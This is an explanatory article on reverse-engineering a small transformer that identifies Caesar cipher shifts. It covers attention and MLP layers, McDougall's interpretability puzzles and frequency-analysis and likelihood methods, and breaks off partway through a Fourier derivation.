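# Reverse-engineering a Caesar cipher in a neural network: what attention does and what MLP layers add

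## The cipher and the parts of a transformer

A Caesar cipher hides a message by replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. It is named after Julius Caesar, who shifted each letter three places, according to the Roman writer Suetonius. The cipher is useless for keeping secrets because anyone can try every shift by hand, but it is a convenient exercise for people who study neural networks because the rule is simple and a small network can learn to break it. In January 2024, Callum McDougall, who ran a monthly series of such exercises, published a small trained network that takes enciphered English and outputs the shift, and invited readers to work out how it works.

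The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Transformers usually alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, though some small ones have only attention layers. The two kinds of layer do different work, and the cipher is simple enough for researchers to ask exactly what each contributes to breaking it.

### Enciphering, deciphering and finding the shift

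Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. If p is the number of a letter in the original message and X is the shift, the enciphered letter is

c = (p + X) mod 26

where "mod 26" means that the count starts again at a after passing z. Wilhelm, in *LLM Foundations*, a draft textbook that opens with McDougall's problem, gives the example "a bay", which becomes "d edb" at shift 3. The a moves from 0 to 3 and the b from 1 to 4, while the y moves from 24 to 27, which wraps round to 1, the letter b. The space stays where it is.

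Enciphering a message with a known shift means applying this formula to each letter, and deciphering it means applying the inverse, p = (c − X) mod 26. When the shift is unknown, only c is given, and a single letter isn't enough to determine X. A "d" may be an a at shift 3, an e at shift 25, or any other letter at some other shift. Finding the shift takes many letters and some knowledge of what English looks like. Even a whole word can fit more than one shift. Moving "river" nine places gives "arena", so the ciphertext "arena" fits both shift 0 and shift 9.

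In McDougall's puzzle, the network outputs the unknown shift as a number from 0 to 25. It does not have to produce the original message.

### One character's path through the network

Suppose a small transformer receives "d edb", and follow the last character, the b.

The first step is to turn letters into numbers. Each character is a token, the unit of text that a transformer works on, and the 26 letters and the space make 27 possible tokens. "d edb" becomes the list 3, 26, 4, 3, 1. An embedding matrix, W_E, then maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers). In the cipher solver that Wilhelm builds by hand, this vector has 27 entries, with a 1 in the place reserved for that character and 0 everywhere else. Trained vectors are usually much harder to interpret, and they can have more or fewer entries than there are possible tokens. Many transformers also add a second vector that marks the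 token's position in the text.

From here on, the network carries one vector for each text position, and layers change it only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the vector at the b's position is the embedding of b plus everything that earlier layers have written there. The stream does no computing itself. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and writes back through another, so a later layer can use what an earlier one wrote.

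An attention layer consists of one or more attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream separately. A head works out, for each position, a weighted average over the positions it can see. To get the weights for position i, it multiplies the vector there by a matrix W_Q, giving a query, and multiplies the vector at each visible position j by a matrix W_K, giving a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, s_ij. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

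A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

If all five scores for the final b are equal, each character gets a weight of 0.2. This is uniform attention, and the head's output is a plain average. If the score for the first d is about 1.39 higher than the other four, that d gets a weight of 0.5 and the others get 0.125 each.

Many transformers apply a causal mask before the softmax, so position i cannot attend to any later position. The second character can then attend only to the first two characters, and only the last can attend to the whole text. In models without the mask, attention is bidirectional, meaning every position can attend to every other.

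What the head averages is a transformed copy of each vector. It multiplies x_j, the residual stream vector at position j, by a matrix W_V, takes the average with the weights above, and multiplies the result by a matrix W_O:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The four matrices form two circuits. W_Q and W_K make up the QK circuit, which determines how much weight each position gets. W_O and W_V make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues separate the two by imagining that the model runs once to record all its attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear function of what it reads, so its output is a weighted sum with no thresholds. The only nonlinear part of a head is therefore the computation of its attention weights.

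An MLP layer has no weights over positions at all. It takes the vector x at one position and adds the following to it:

MLP(x) = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of W_in, with its matching entry of the bias vector b, makes up one neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of x and outputs zero until that sum passes a threshold. W_out determines what an active neuron adds to the residual stream. Without ReLU, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Their account of MLP layers uses GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many language models use instead.

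The formula contains no index for any other position, so an MLP layer applies the same function separately to the vector at the b and the vector at the d. Only attention moves information between positions. Without attention heads, a transformer would have to guess the shift from each character on its own, however many MLP layers it had, and a space would give it no information. For the final b of "d edb", the best guess would be e, the most common letter in English, which would make the shift 23. In the frequency table that Wilhelm uses, e makes up 12.7 percent of letters, so this strategy succeeds on about one letter in eight if all shifts are equally common. It fails here because the b stands for y.

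An MLP layer placed after an attention layer can still use information from the rest of the text, because the attention heads have already added some of it to the vector the MLP reads. The MLP can apply nonlinear operations to that information, but it has no other access to the rest of the text.

Most transformers also have layer normalisation, which rescales a vector just before it enters a layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. Like an MLP, it acts on one position at a time, and models without MLP layers may include it too. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in it except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the input, but only mildly so, since it scales the whole vector by a single factor.

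The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into scores called logits, one for each possible answer. A language model has a logit for every token that might come next, but a cipher solver needs only 26, one per shift. Each logit is the dot product of the final vector with W_U's vector for that shift, plus a constant in some models. The shift with the largest logit is the network's answer, and another softmax converts all 26 logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is the sum of the outputs of the embedding and the layers, each logit is also a sum of their contributions, apart from the rescaling in any last normalisation. In an attention-only model, each logit can be split further into contributions along separate paths from input to output, which is called path expansion.

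### What it means to reverse-engineer a network

During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the entries of all these matrices until the network's answers are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method that the finished numbers carry out. Elhage and colleagues compare recovering this method to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four current meanings of the term, two of them technical. The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow one requires a causal account of how intermediate values in the network lead from input to output. The narrow standard is more useful for the cipher, because finding letter frequencies somewhere inside a network does not establish that the network uses them to pick its answer.

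In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering in three steps. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test whether the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour, returning to an earlier step if it does not. They think the field has often skipped the testing and treated hypotheses as conclusions. As a practical test, Wilhelm proposes that someone who understands a trained network should be able to write weights by hand that give similar output.

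Such work usually produces a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. (The term is narrower in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", where it means a pair of matrices inside one head.) A well-known example is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. It needs two heads, one in each layer. The first records at each position which token came just before it. The second attends to positions whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token there. After "ABABA", the circuit predicts B because B followed A earlier.

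Researchers commonly judge a proposed circuit on three criteria, according to Sharkey and colleagues. It should reproduce the full network's behaviour (faithfulness), contain no unnecessary parts (minimality) and include everything that matters for the task (completeness). However, the same review cites work in which circuits matched a model's average performance on a task but matched it poorly on individual inputs. In a large language model, much of the work is finding the few components that are relevant to the task. A cipher solver is trained for only one task, so most of its components are likely to be relevant, and the harder question is what each one does.

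### Why researchers practise on tiny models

With a toy task, the researcher knows the rule that generated the data, can produce unlimited test cases, and can often work out in advance what a good solution would look like. A tiny network also takes little compute to run and has few enough weights to inspect in full. For example, one network in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series inspired by McDougall's and running in 2026, reads ten symbols and counts how many are distinct. According to *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a blog post that analyses it, this network has two attention layers with four heads each, no MLP layers, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and 9,600 parameters (adjustable numbers). It got every count right on a held-out test set.

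We can know what task a network performs without knowing how it performs it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition. People might do this task with simple carries, but the transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

How small a network must be for people to understand it completely depends on the standard of understanding. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed a strict one. An explanation should make it possible to calculate the network's accuracy from its structure, at least as efficiently as by running it on random examples. The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32. They could not fully explain a 432-parameter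 network trained to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, although they could say what several of its neurons computed. By ARC's standard, a 9,600-parameter network from a solved puzzle is only partly understood. Puzzle solvers generally set a lower standard, an account of the main algorithm backed by experiments on the network.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that lessons from toy models may not carry over to large ones. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers have picked tasks because they are easy to study, which makes the work look easier than it is. The induction circuit is evidence that lessons can carry over. Elhage and colleagues first found it in their two-layer models, then found many heads of the same kind, built in the same way, in large language models.

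## The published puzzle model, and whether it has MLP layers

The cipher puzzle was the last of five that Callum McDougall set between August 2023 and January 2024. McDougall (2023) collected them in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* to accompany the first chapter of the course material for ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety. Readers had about a month to solve each puzzle, and the next post in the series gave the solution and credited the best entry.

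| Puzzle | Task | Attention | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Find the first character that occurs only once | 2 layers, 3 heads in the second | None mentioned in the solution |
| September 2023 | Add two numbers | 2 layers, 3 heads each | None |
| October 2023 | Sort a list | 1 layer, 2 heads | None |
| November 2023 | Tell whether a running total is positive, negative or zero | 1 layer, 1 head | One |
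| January 2024 | Name the shift of a Caesar cipher | 2 layers, 2 heads each | Contradictory description |

In the September model, attention does a computation that seems to require an MLP. To add two numbers, the model has to detect whether two digits sum to 10 or more, which carries a 1 into the next column. In *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*, McDougall explains that a head attends to whichever of the two digits comes first in the order 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. That digit alone determines the carry, if we ignore carries from other columns. If it is 0, the sum can't reach 10. If it is 9, the other digit isn't 0, because the head would have attended to the 0 instead, so the sum is at least 10. If it is 1, the other digit is neither 0 nor 9, so the sum is at most 9. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the list, so an attended digit below 5 means no carry,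 and any other digit means a carry. The threshold comes from the softmax, which selects the digit to attend to.

The October model sorts a list by attending from each number to the smallest larger number in the list and copying it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which builds on McDougall's analysis, attributes the choice of number to the QK circuit and the copying to the OV circuit. McDougall's solution reports that when three numbers are close together, the smallest often attends more to the largest than to the middle one, although the middle one should come next. The model can still answer correctly because attending to the largest also raises the middle number's logit a little, while attending to the middle number lowers the largest one's. In these cases, a prediction based only on the attention weights would be wrong.

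McDougall also trained a palindrome detector for a related set of puzzles, *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Solvers had to complete the network by setting the weights of one attention head by hand.

The monthly series stopped after the cipher puzzle. At a meeting on 27 March 2026, members of Bau Lab (2026), David Bau's research group at Northeastern University, recalled that McDougall had made only a few puzzles before his job took up his time. They wanted to revive the puzzles to teach newcomers and to see the work of students who write to the lab hoping to do research. The first new puzzle, Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), came out in April with two attention-only models that find the largest number in a list. The one-layer model reads numbers from 0 to 9. The two-layer model reads numbers up to 99 as separate digits, so it has to combine the tens with the units.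 The puzzle about counting distinct symbols followed in May. Bau Lab then took a summer break, with a new puzzle planned for September.

### Training the model to name the shift

For the cipher puzzle, McDougall enciphered each English text with a randomly chosen shift and left spaces and punctuation unchanged. The model has to predict the shift at every position, so a text of 30 characters produces 30 predictions, all with the same correct answer.

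Training minimised the cross-entropy loss. At each position, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct shift. A model that gives all 26 shifts the same probability has a loss of ln 26, or about 3.26, and a model that is certain and correct has a loss of 0. With the letter frequencies Wilhelm uses, even an ideal solver has an average loss of about 2.90 after seeing only one letter. A high loss after one letter therefore reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't mean that the model has learned a poor method.

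McDougall describes the architecture as two attention layers with two heads each. He trained the model with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero unless they help the model fit the data. He used Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and reduced the overall learning rate linearly during training. In his announcement, he does not give the width of the residual stream or mention layer normalisation, which the September and October models had.

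### What the three datasets offer a solver

The puzzle has three modes, with the same task, architecture and training procedure but different data. For easy mode, McDougall sampled from the 100 most frequent three-letter words in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in proportion to their frequency in the book, and put spaces between them. A few very common words, such as "the", make some letters much more frequent than others, so a solver can look for the shift that best explains which letters are most frequent.

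It can also recognise whole words. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter strings, and 100 words at 26 shifts can produce at most 2,600 of them. "The" at shift 3 becomes "wkh", which is strong evidence for shift 3 because few, if any, other words on the list could produce it. A string is ambiguous only if the list contains two words that are shifts of each other, as "add" and "bee" are. The spaces mark where each word begins, but they can't be used on their own to identify the shift because they come after every third letter at any shift.

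In medium mode, McDougall drew the same 100 words with equal probability, so "the" accounts for only one word in a hundred. A letter's frequency then depends on how many words on the list contain it, not on how common those words are. This probably makes letter frequencies more even, so they provide less evidence about the shift, but the words are still almost as easy to recognise. Performance should therefore drop more from easy to medium mode for a solver that relies on letter frequencies than for one that recognises words.

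A researcher could test which method a trained model uses by shuffling the letters of its input text. Shuffling keeps the letter frequencies the same but destroys the words. A model that uses only frequencies would give the same answer at a position that can see the whole text.

Hard mode uses random slices of OpenWebText, a large collection of text from web pages. McDougall converted capitals to lower case and kept only the 26 letters, the newline, the space and eight punctuation marks, which raises the number of possible characters from 27 to 36. Words now vary in length and a solver can no longer rely on a short list of them, but overall letter frequencies should be close to those of ordinary English.

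The unshifted characters also provide clues that the other two modes lack. A single letter between two spaces is usually "a" or "I", and a letter just after an apostrophe is often the s of "it's" or the t of "don't". To use these clues, a model has to relate a letter to its neighbours, which a plain average of the letters does not do. The possible gain from going beyond letter counts therefore depends on the mode.

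### The contradiction in the announcement

In the January announcement, McDougall writes that the model "is attention only". Three sentences later, he says he expects the problem to be easier than some of the others, but adds that "the presence of MLPs does provide a different kind of challenge". An attention-only model has no MLPs, so the two statements can't both be true of the cipher model.

The second statement was probably copied from the previous puzzle's announcement. It appears word for word in McDougall's November post, where it makes sense because that model has an MLP layer and the two before it did not. He evidently reused text from month to month, since the sentence about weight decay, Adam and the learning rate is identical in the November and January posts, and almost identical in *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*.

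McDougall did change the description of the architecture. In November, he wrote that the model was "not attention only" and had one attention layer with a single head, and one MLP layer. In January, he dropped the "not" and the MLP layer and described two layers with two heads each. No earlier puzzle in the series had that combination, so he must have written it for the cipher model. It is easier to overlook an old sentence further down than to make all these changes by accident.

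This is an inference from the wording and could be wrong, for example if McDougall changed the model after describing it. In November 2025, McDougall's series page showed no comments on the announcement, so nobody had raised the problem there by then.

The description of the model's attention has a similar problem. McDougall writes that the model has "bidirectional attention" and that the shift will therefore be easier to predict at later positions. But with bidirectional attention, every position can attend to the whole text, so later positions have no more evidence than earlier ones. They have more only if the model uses a causal mask. "Bidirectional" is therefore probably a slip, although the model may really be bidirectional and McDougall may have been wrong about the later positions.

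### How to settle the question

Anyone with the trained model could find out in a few minutes whether it has MLP layers, for example by reading its configuration, the list of settings that fixes the network's shape. *Interpreting a Trigram Model*, an undated worklog about a different puzzle, starts with this step. That model's configuration includes the entry "d_mlp: 20", so it has an MLP layer with 20 neurons. The entry doesn't show whether the task requires the MLP, and the worklog's author later trained a version without it.

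Listing the weight matrices in the checkpoint, the file of trained weights, would give more direct evidence. If the model has MLP layers, the file will contain W_in and W_out matrices as well as the attention heads' matrices.

Sometimes the total number of weights is enough. The symbol-counting model in *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* has 22 possible tokens, so with its 32-dimensional residual stream the embedding and unembedding matrices each need 22 × 32 = 704 weights. Each attention layer needs four matrices of 32 × 32 across its heads, or 4,096 weights. The total is

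704 + 2 × 4,096 + 704 = 9,600

which is exactly the model's parameter count and leaves nothing for an MLP. A single MLP layer of the usual size, with 128 neurons, would add 8,192 weights before any biases.

You usually can't tell from the weights whether attention is bidirectional, because the mask is normally a fixed rule and not something the model learns. You can test for it by changing the last character of a text and comparing the model's output at the first position before and after. With a causal mask, that output cannot change, so if it does, attention at the first position includes later characters.

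McDougall's announcement links to a Colab notebook and to an interactive Streamlit page, which he says has more details. Neither the cipher model's configuration nor a list of its weight matrices has been found, but the configuration and checkpoint may be in ARENA's GitHub repository, which hosts the programme's exercises and Streamlit pages.

There is no known published solution either. McDougall normally gave the solution to one puzzle when he announced the next, and no puzzle followed this one. He also put fuller solutions to some earlier puzzles on the Streamlit pages and his own website, so one for the cipher puzzle may be there. Wilhelm, whose entry McDougall judged the best for November, directs readers to the trained cipher model but builds a separate solver by hand. McDougall's wording is therefore the only known evidence that the puzzle model is attention-only.

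## How attention alone can find the shift

The usual way to break a Caesar cipher by hand is frequency analysis. The most common letter in English is e, so if h is the most common letter in a long ciphertext, the shift is probably 3. Rose-Hulman's *DTTF/NB479* course slides recommend comparing the frequencies of all 26 letters with those of English, as more robust than looking for e alone, though harder to compute by hand. This method suits a transformer well because it takes only an average, which an attention head can compute, and 26 dot products, which the unembedding already computes.

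In a draft textbook, Wilhelm builds a network of this kind with one attention layer and no MLP. McDougall's trained model has two attention layers and may work differently, but Wilhelm's network gives us a specific method to look for in the trained model's weights.

### A solver built by hand

Wilhelm uses the embedding described earlier, called a one-hot code because each vector contains a single 1. The attention head then has to average these vectors with equal weights. Setting W_Q to zero is enough, since it makes every score zero and therefore every weight equal. Wilhelm sets W_O W_V to the identity matrix, so the head averages the vectors unchanged.

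The average of one-hot vectors gives the frequency of each character. At the last position of "d edb", it is 0.4 for d and 0.2 each for e, b and the space. With a causal mask, each position has the character frequencies of the text up to and including that position. For "bab", the entry for b is 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 2/3 at the third. Wilhelm takes the answer from the last position because it has the most evidence.

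Write f(i) for the fraction of characters that are letter i, and t(i) for the frequency of letter i in ordinary English. If the shift is k, the ciphertext letter i stands for the letter i − k, so its expected frequency is

t_k(i) = t(i − k)

with i − k taken mod 26. This is the frequency template for shift k. Wilhelm stores the 26 templates as the columns of the unembedding matrix, so the logit for shift k is

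s_k = Σ_i f(i) · t_k(i)

and the largest logit gives the answer. If the space has the same entry in every column, zero for instance, it has no effect on which shift wins.

Wilhelm's printed line of code for making the templates contains a mistake. For shift 2, it correctly moves the frequencies of y and z to the front, but then continues from c instead of a. The frequencies of a and b disappear, those of y and z occur twice, and the rest stay where they were. For shift 0, it produces 52 numbers instead of 26. The second half of the line should be `base_freq[:-rot]`, which gives a correct rotation at every shift.

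The draft doesn't report the solver's accuracy, and its heading "Improving the Accuracy" has no text under it yet. Wilhelm's diagram shows the network outputting 3 for "d edb". But with correctly rotated templates from his frequency table, shift 3 scores only 0.040, while shift 25 scores highest at 0.061. Shift 25 would turn the text into "e fec", which matches well because it contains two e's, and four letters are too few for letter frequencies to identify the shift reliably.

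### Why the largest dot product is the closest match

It may seem more natural to choose the template with the smallest squared error, the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected frequencies. Wilhelm proves that this always gives the same answer. Expanding the squares gives

Σ_i (f(i) − t_k(i))² = Σ_i f(i)² − 2 s_k + Σ_i t_k(i)²

The first term doesn't depend on k. Neither does the last, because every template contains the same 26 numbers in a different order, so all templates have the same length as vectors. Only −2 s_k varies with the shift, and the error is smallest where s_k is largest. (The misprinted templates have different lengths, so the proof would not apply to them.)

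Take an alphabet of three letters with t = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The templates are

t_0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), t_1 = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), t_2 = (0.3, 0.1, 0.6)

and suppose that a ten-letter ciphertext has one a, six b's and three c's, so f = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The scores are 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, and shift 1 wins. The squared errors are 0.38, 0 and 0.38, which give the same winner.

The equivalence is familiar from cryptography teaching. *Breaking Vigenere* (Rosenberg, 2023) includes an exercise in which students find the rotation at the smallest distance from English by scaling the frequency lists to unit length and taking the largest dot product. The exercise uses the Vigenère cipher, which cycles through several Caesar shifts, so the letters that share a shift form their own Caesar cipher.

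The right shift stands out more clearly when the English templates resemble each other less. Pete's *Why the attack on Vigenère works* states as a lemma that the dot product of two templates depends only on the distance between their shifts and is largest, at 0.066, when the shifts are equal. Hart's *Mathematical Introduction to Cryptography* adds that it is at most 0.045 for any two different shifts. In a long text, the right shift should therefore score about 0.066 and the next-highest shifts 0.045. With Wilhelm's table, the next-highest shifts are those 11 places from the right one in either direction, which line up the t's of one template with the e's of the other.

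A short text is noisier. If letters were independent draws from Wilhelm's table, each would contribute an average of 0.021 to the right shift's lead over one of these rivals, with a standard deviation of about 0.048. The average over 25 letters would have a standard deviation of about 0.010, so the expected lead is roughly twice the noise. The 32-character texts in Wilhelm's code would contain about 25 letters, so the solver should usually, but not always, find the right shift for them.

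Wilhelm's solver can also rank the right shift first and still have a high loss. Softmax gives almost equal probabilities to logits of 0.066 for the right shift and 0.045 for its closest rivals. Even on a long text that matches English perfectly, the solver would give the right shift a probability of about 4 percent, for a loss of 3.23, barely better than the 3.26 of a uniform guess. Multiplying the whole unembedding matrix by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged and make the right shift about eight times as probable as either of its closest rivals. A model trained to minimise cross-entropy should therefore have much larger weights than Wilhelm's, even if it uses the same method.

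### Scoring by likelihood instead

Squared error is not the best measure of fit if the aim is to find the most probable shift. Suppose that all shifts are equally likely beforehand and that letters are independent, which ignores the information in letter pairs. The most probable shift is then the one under which the observed letters are most likely. If letter i occurs n_i times, the log-likelihood of shift k is

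L_k = Σ_i n_i · log t(i − k)

This is linear in the letter counts, just as s_k is linear in the frequencies. An attention-only model can compute it with the same architecture by storing the logarithms of the frequencies, instead of the frequencies, in the unembedding matrix.

The two methods can give different answers. Let t = (0.6, 0.39, 0.01), and suppose a 20-letter ciphertext has 12 a's, 3 b's and 5 c's, so f = (0.6, 0.15, 0.25).

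| Shift | Template | Dot product | Log-likelihood per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) | 0.421 | −1.60 |
| 1 | (0.01, 0.6, 0.39) | 0.194 | −3.08 |
| 2 | (0.39, 0.01, 0.6) | 0.386 | −1.38 |

The dot product picks shift 0, because the most common letter in the ciphertext then lines up with the most common letter in the language. But under shift 0, the five c's stand for a letter that should occur once in a hundred. Under shift 2, only the three b's stand for a letter that rare, and the text as a whole is about 75 times as likely as under shift 0. A dot product with the plain frequencies hardly distinguishes a rare letter from an impossible one, while using the logarithms of the frequencies penalises rare letters heavily.

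Codebreakers used logarithms for this long before neural networks. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, finds each shift of a Vigenère cipher by adding up a score for each letter. Turing wrote the paper at Bletchley Park between 1941 and 1942, according to The National Archives in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography Part 1*, and 2015 is the date of the typeset edition. If a shift would make a ciphertext letter stand for a letter of frequency P, the score is the logarithm of 25P/(1 − P). This compares the shift with the average of the other 25, so it differs slightly from log P. In Turing's example, the nine letters of the first column score −17 under key B, mainly because one of them would have to be a q, which subtracts 26 points. Turing notes that treating the letters as independent evidence is only approximately correct.

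*caesar.c* (King and Eldridge, 1989), the source code of a small Unix program, comes even closer to the calculation that an attention-only model could do. The program counts the letters in up to the first 2,048 characters, takes the dot product of the counts with the logarithms of English letter frequencies at each of the 26 rotations, and picks the rotation with the highest result. According to a comment in the code, the logarithms are there "to weight low probs REAL low". The US Naval Academy's *Demo*, a web page that breaks Caesar ciphers, also chooses the shift with the highest likelihood.

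Like the dot product, though, the likelihood gets "d edb" wrong. It is highest at shift 10, which gives "t utr", a different wrong answer from the dot product's.

### Which template would training produce?

Cross-entropy loss rewards accurate probabilities, so it should push a model towards logarithms. Weight decay partly counteracts this because it penalizes the large negative entries for rare letters, which are seldom used. A trained model could well end up with something in between.

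The embedding matrix alone won't reveal which template a model has. Wilhelm points out that nearly any embedding can work and that training is likely to pick an arbitrary one. As long as the 27 embedding vectors are linearly independent, later matrices can undo whatever mixing the embedding introduced. The place to look is the product of all the matrices along the path through the head,

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

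where entry (k, i) is the amount by which full attention to letter i raises the logit for shift k. If the model does frequency analysis, this entry should depend only on i − k, so each row should be the row above it moved one place along.

The relative gaps between entries in a row then distinguish the two templates. With plain frequencies, the gap between e and t is about five times the gap between k and q. With logarithms, the gap between k and q is about six times the gap between e and t, because k is roughly eight times as common as q. The overall scale of M doesn't help distinguish the templates, and neither does a constant added to a whole column, since a softmax ignores anything added equally to all logits.

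Elhage and colleagues would expect a one-layer model to be readable in this way. They describe a single attention layer as mostly a generalised linear model, but warn that its expanded matrices can be far too large to understand. In easy mode, however, the cipher's M has only 26 rows and 27 columns.

A real transformer differs from Wilhelm's solver in several ways that affect what these matrices should look like. The predictions below come from the equations, not from measurements of a trained model.

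### The current letter gets counted too heavily

An attention layer adds its output to the residual stream, which already contains the embedding of the current character. Wilhelm's printed code leaves out this addition and computes the logits from the attention output alone. If a transformer used his weights with the addition included, the logit for shift k at a position with letter c would be

t_k(c) + s_k

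After n characters, each earlier letter has a weight of 1/n in this sum and the current letter has a weight of 1 + 1/n, which is n + 1 times as much. The average therefore has little effect on the answer. For "d edb", the answer changes from 25 to 23, which is also the best guess from the final b alone.

Scaling up W_O W_V would make the leak relatively small. Alternatively, the head could write its average into dimensions of the residual stream that the embedding doesn't use, and the unembedding could read only from those. Elhage and colleagues observe that embeddings in the models they examined occupy a fairly small part of the stream, leaving most dimensions free. They also found heads that attend mainly to the current token and seem to write a negative copy of what they read, possibly to delete it. One of McDougall's four heads could delete the current letter this way.

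The leak can also be useful, because the current letter is evidence about the shift like any other letter, and the direct path from embedding to unembedding is a convenient way to include it.

The matrix W_U W_E describes this direct path, so it would show which solution a model has found. If the model suppresses the current letter, the entries within each column should be nearly equal. If it uses the current letter as evidence, the matrix should have the same shifted rows as M, with entries about as large as one letter's contribution through the attention heads. Much larger entries would mean that the model's answers depend too much on the current letter.

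### An average doesn't record how many letters there were

Uniform attention gives the same output for a text and for the same text written twice, but the evidence differs. In the 20-letter example, shift 2 was about 75 times as likely as shift 0. With 40 letters in the same proportions, it would be about 5,600 times as likely, because L_k is a sum over letters, and doubling it squares the ratio. Turing's method and *caesar.c* both add scores this way, so their totals grow with the length of the text.

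A model that averages has the same confidence for a given set of letter frequencies, however long the text is. If training sets that confidence to suit texts of medium length, the model will be overconfident after a few letters and underconfident after many. This doesn't necessarily change which shift the model ranks highest, but it raises the loss, and McDougall's model had to predict the shift at every position.

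Attention can approximate a sum if one position absorbs most of the weight. Suppose that every text begins with a special token whose score is higher than a letter's by ln M, here with M standing for a large number. After n letters, each letter gets a weight of

1 / (M + n)

When M is much larger than n, each letter's attention weight is close to 1/M regardless of text length, so the head's output is approximately the letter counts divided by M. With M = 1,000, ten letters together get about 1 percent of the attention, and a hundred letters get about 9 percent. A large W_O W_V can then scale the output back up. The special token's contribution must not favour any shift over another.

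*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) provides experimental evidence from a related task that such a token matters. Its networks take ten symbols from an alphabet of 32 and output, at each position, how often that symbol occurs in the sequence. Each network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. With softmax attention and no special token, networks came close to perfect accuracy only when both the embedding size and the number of MLP neurons exceeded the size of the alphabet. With a token added at the beginning, a network with two MLP neurons reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Behrens and colleagues attribute the difference to softmax, which makes attention weights sum to 1. Anything that all symbols have in common therefore has the same strength in the weighted average however many symbols match, so it can't serve as a counter. In the successful network,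 the attention on the extra token varied with the count. The same networks could count without the token when the softmax was removed, since their weights no longer had to sum to 1.

The 27 characters of McDougall's easy and medium modes include no special token. The space could partly replace one, but there is one space for every three letters regardless of the text's length, so a fixed preference for spaces would again produce an average. The model would need a preference that weakens along the text. If a space gets 97 times a letter's weight near the beginning and the same weight as a letter near the end, the share of attention going to letters rises from about 3 percent to 75 percent, and the evidence counts 25 times as much.

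To test for this, a researcher could check whether the scores that the QK circuit gives to spaces fall as the query position increases. In a model with a beginning token, the score for that token should be high from every position, and its column in M should be nearly constant. A simpler check uses the logits. On texts with fixed letter proportions, the logit gap between the best two shifts stays level along the text if the model averages and grows in proportion to the number of letters if it sums. A final layer normalisation rescales the vector and can remove this growth unless the vector also contains a component of fixed size.

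### First letters of words

How often a letter appears depends on the position in the word. In English, a large share of words begin with t or a, but relatively few begin with e, the most common letter overall. Two texts with the same overall letter frequencies can therefore provide different evidence about the shift.

A second attention layer can use this. In the first layer, a head attends from each character to the one before it and writes a mark if that character is a space. In the second layer, a head attends to the marked positions and averages the letters there. Its output is a list of first-letter frequencies, which the unembedding compares with 26 shifted templates as before, but now the templates are for the first letters of English words. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head changes the keys that a later head uses. Their induction circuit also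 depends on it.

Easy and medium modes don't need the second layer for this. All their words have three letters, so if a text starts at the beginning of a word, every fourth character, starting with the first, begins a word. A head that can recognise positions four apart could collect first letters directly, and other heads could collect second and third letters. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that attend mainly by relative position. They explain that position vectors made of sine waves make this possible. In hard mode, word lengths vary, so the model has to find the spaces.

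In the two-layer design, one first-layer head should attend almost entirely to the previous position. The second-layer QK circuit should respond strongly to what this head writes for a space and about equally weakly to what it writes for each of the 26 letters. If it responded differently to different letters, the second-layer head would be doing something other than finding the starts of words. In the positional design, the attention pattern should repeat every four characters and stay the same when the letters change. In both designs, the rows of the head's own version of M should match first-letter frequencies better than overall letter frequencies.

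### The same calculation as a sum of waves

Computing s_k for all 26 shifts means sliding the English frequencies around the alphabet and taking a dot product at each step. Mathematicians call this operation a circular correlation, and Fourier transforms simplify it. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of 26 numbers as a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles as it goes once round the alphabet. For a wave with ω cycles, define

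F(ω) = Σ_m f(m) · exp(−2πi · ωm/26)

where m is the number of a letter and i is the square root of −1. Define T(ω) in the same way from the English frequencies t, and S(ω) from the scores s_k. Substituting the definition of s_k then gives

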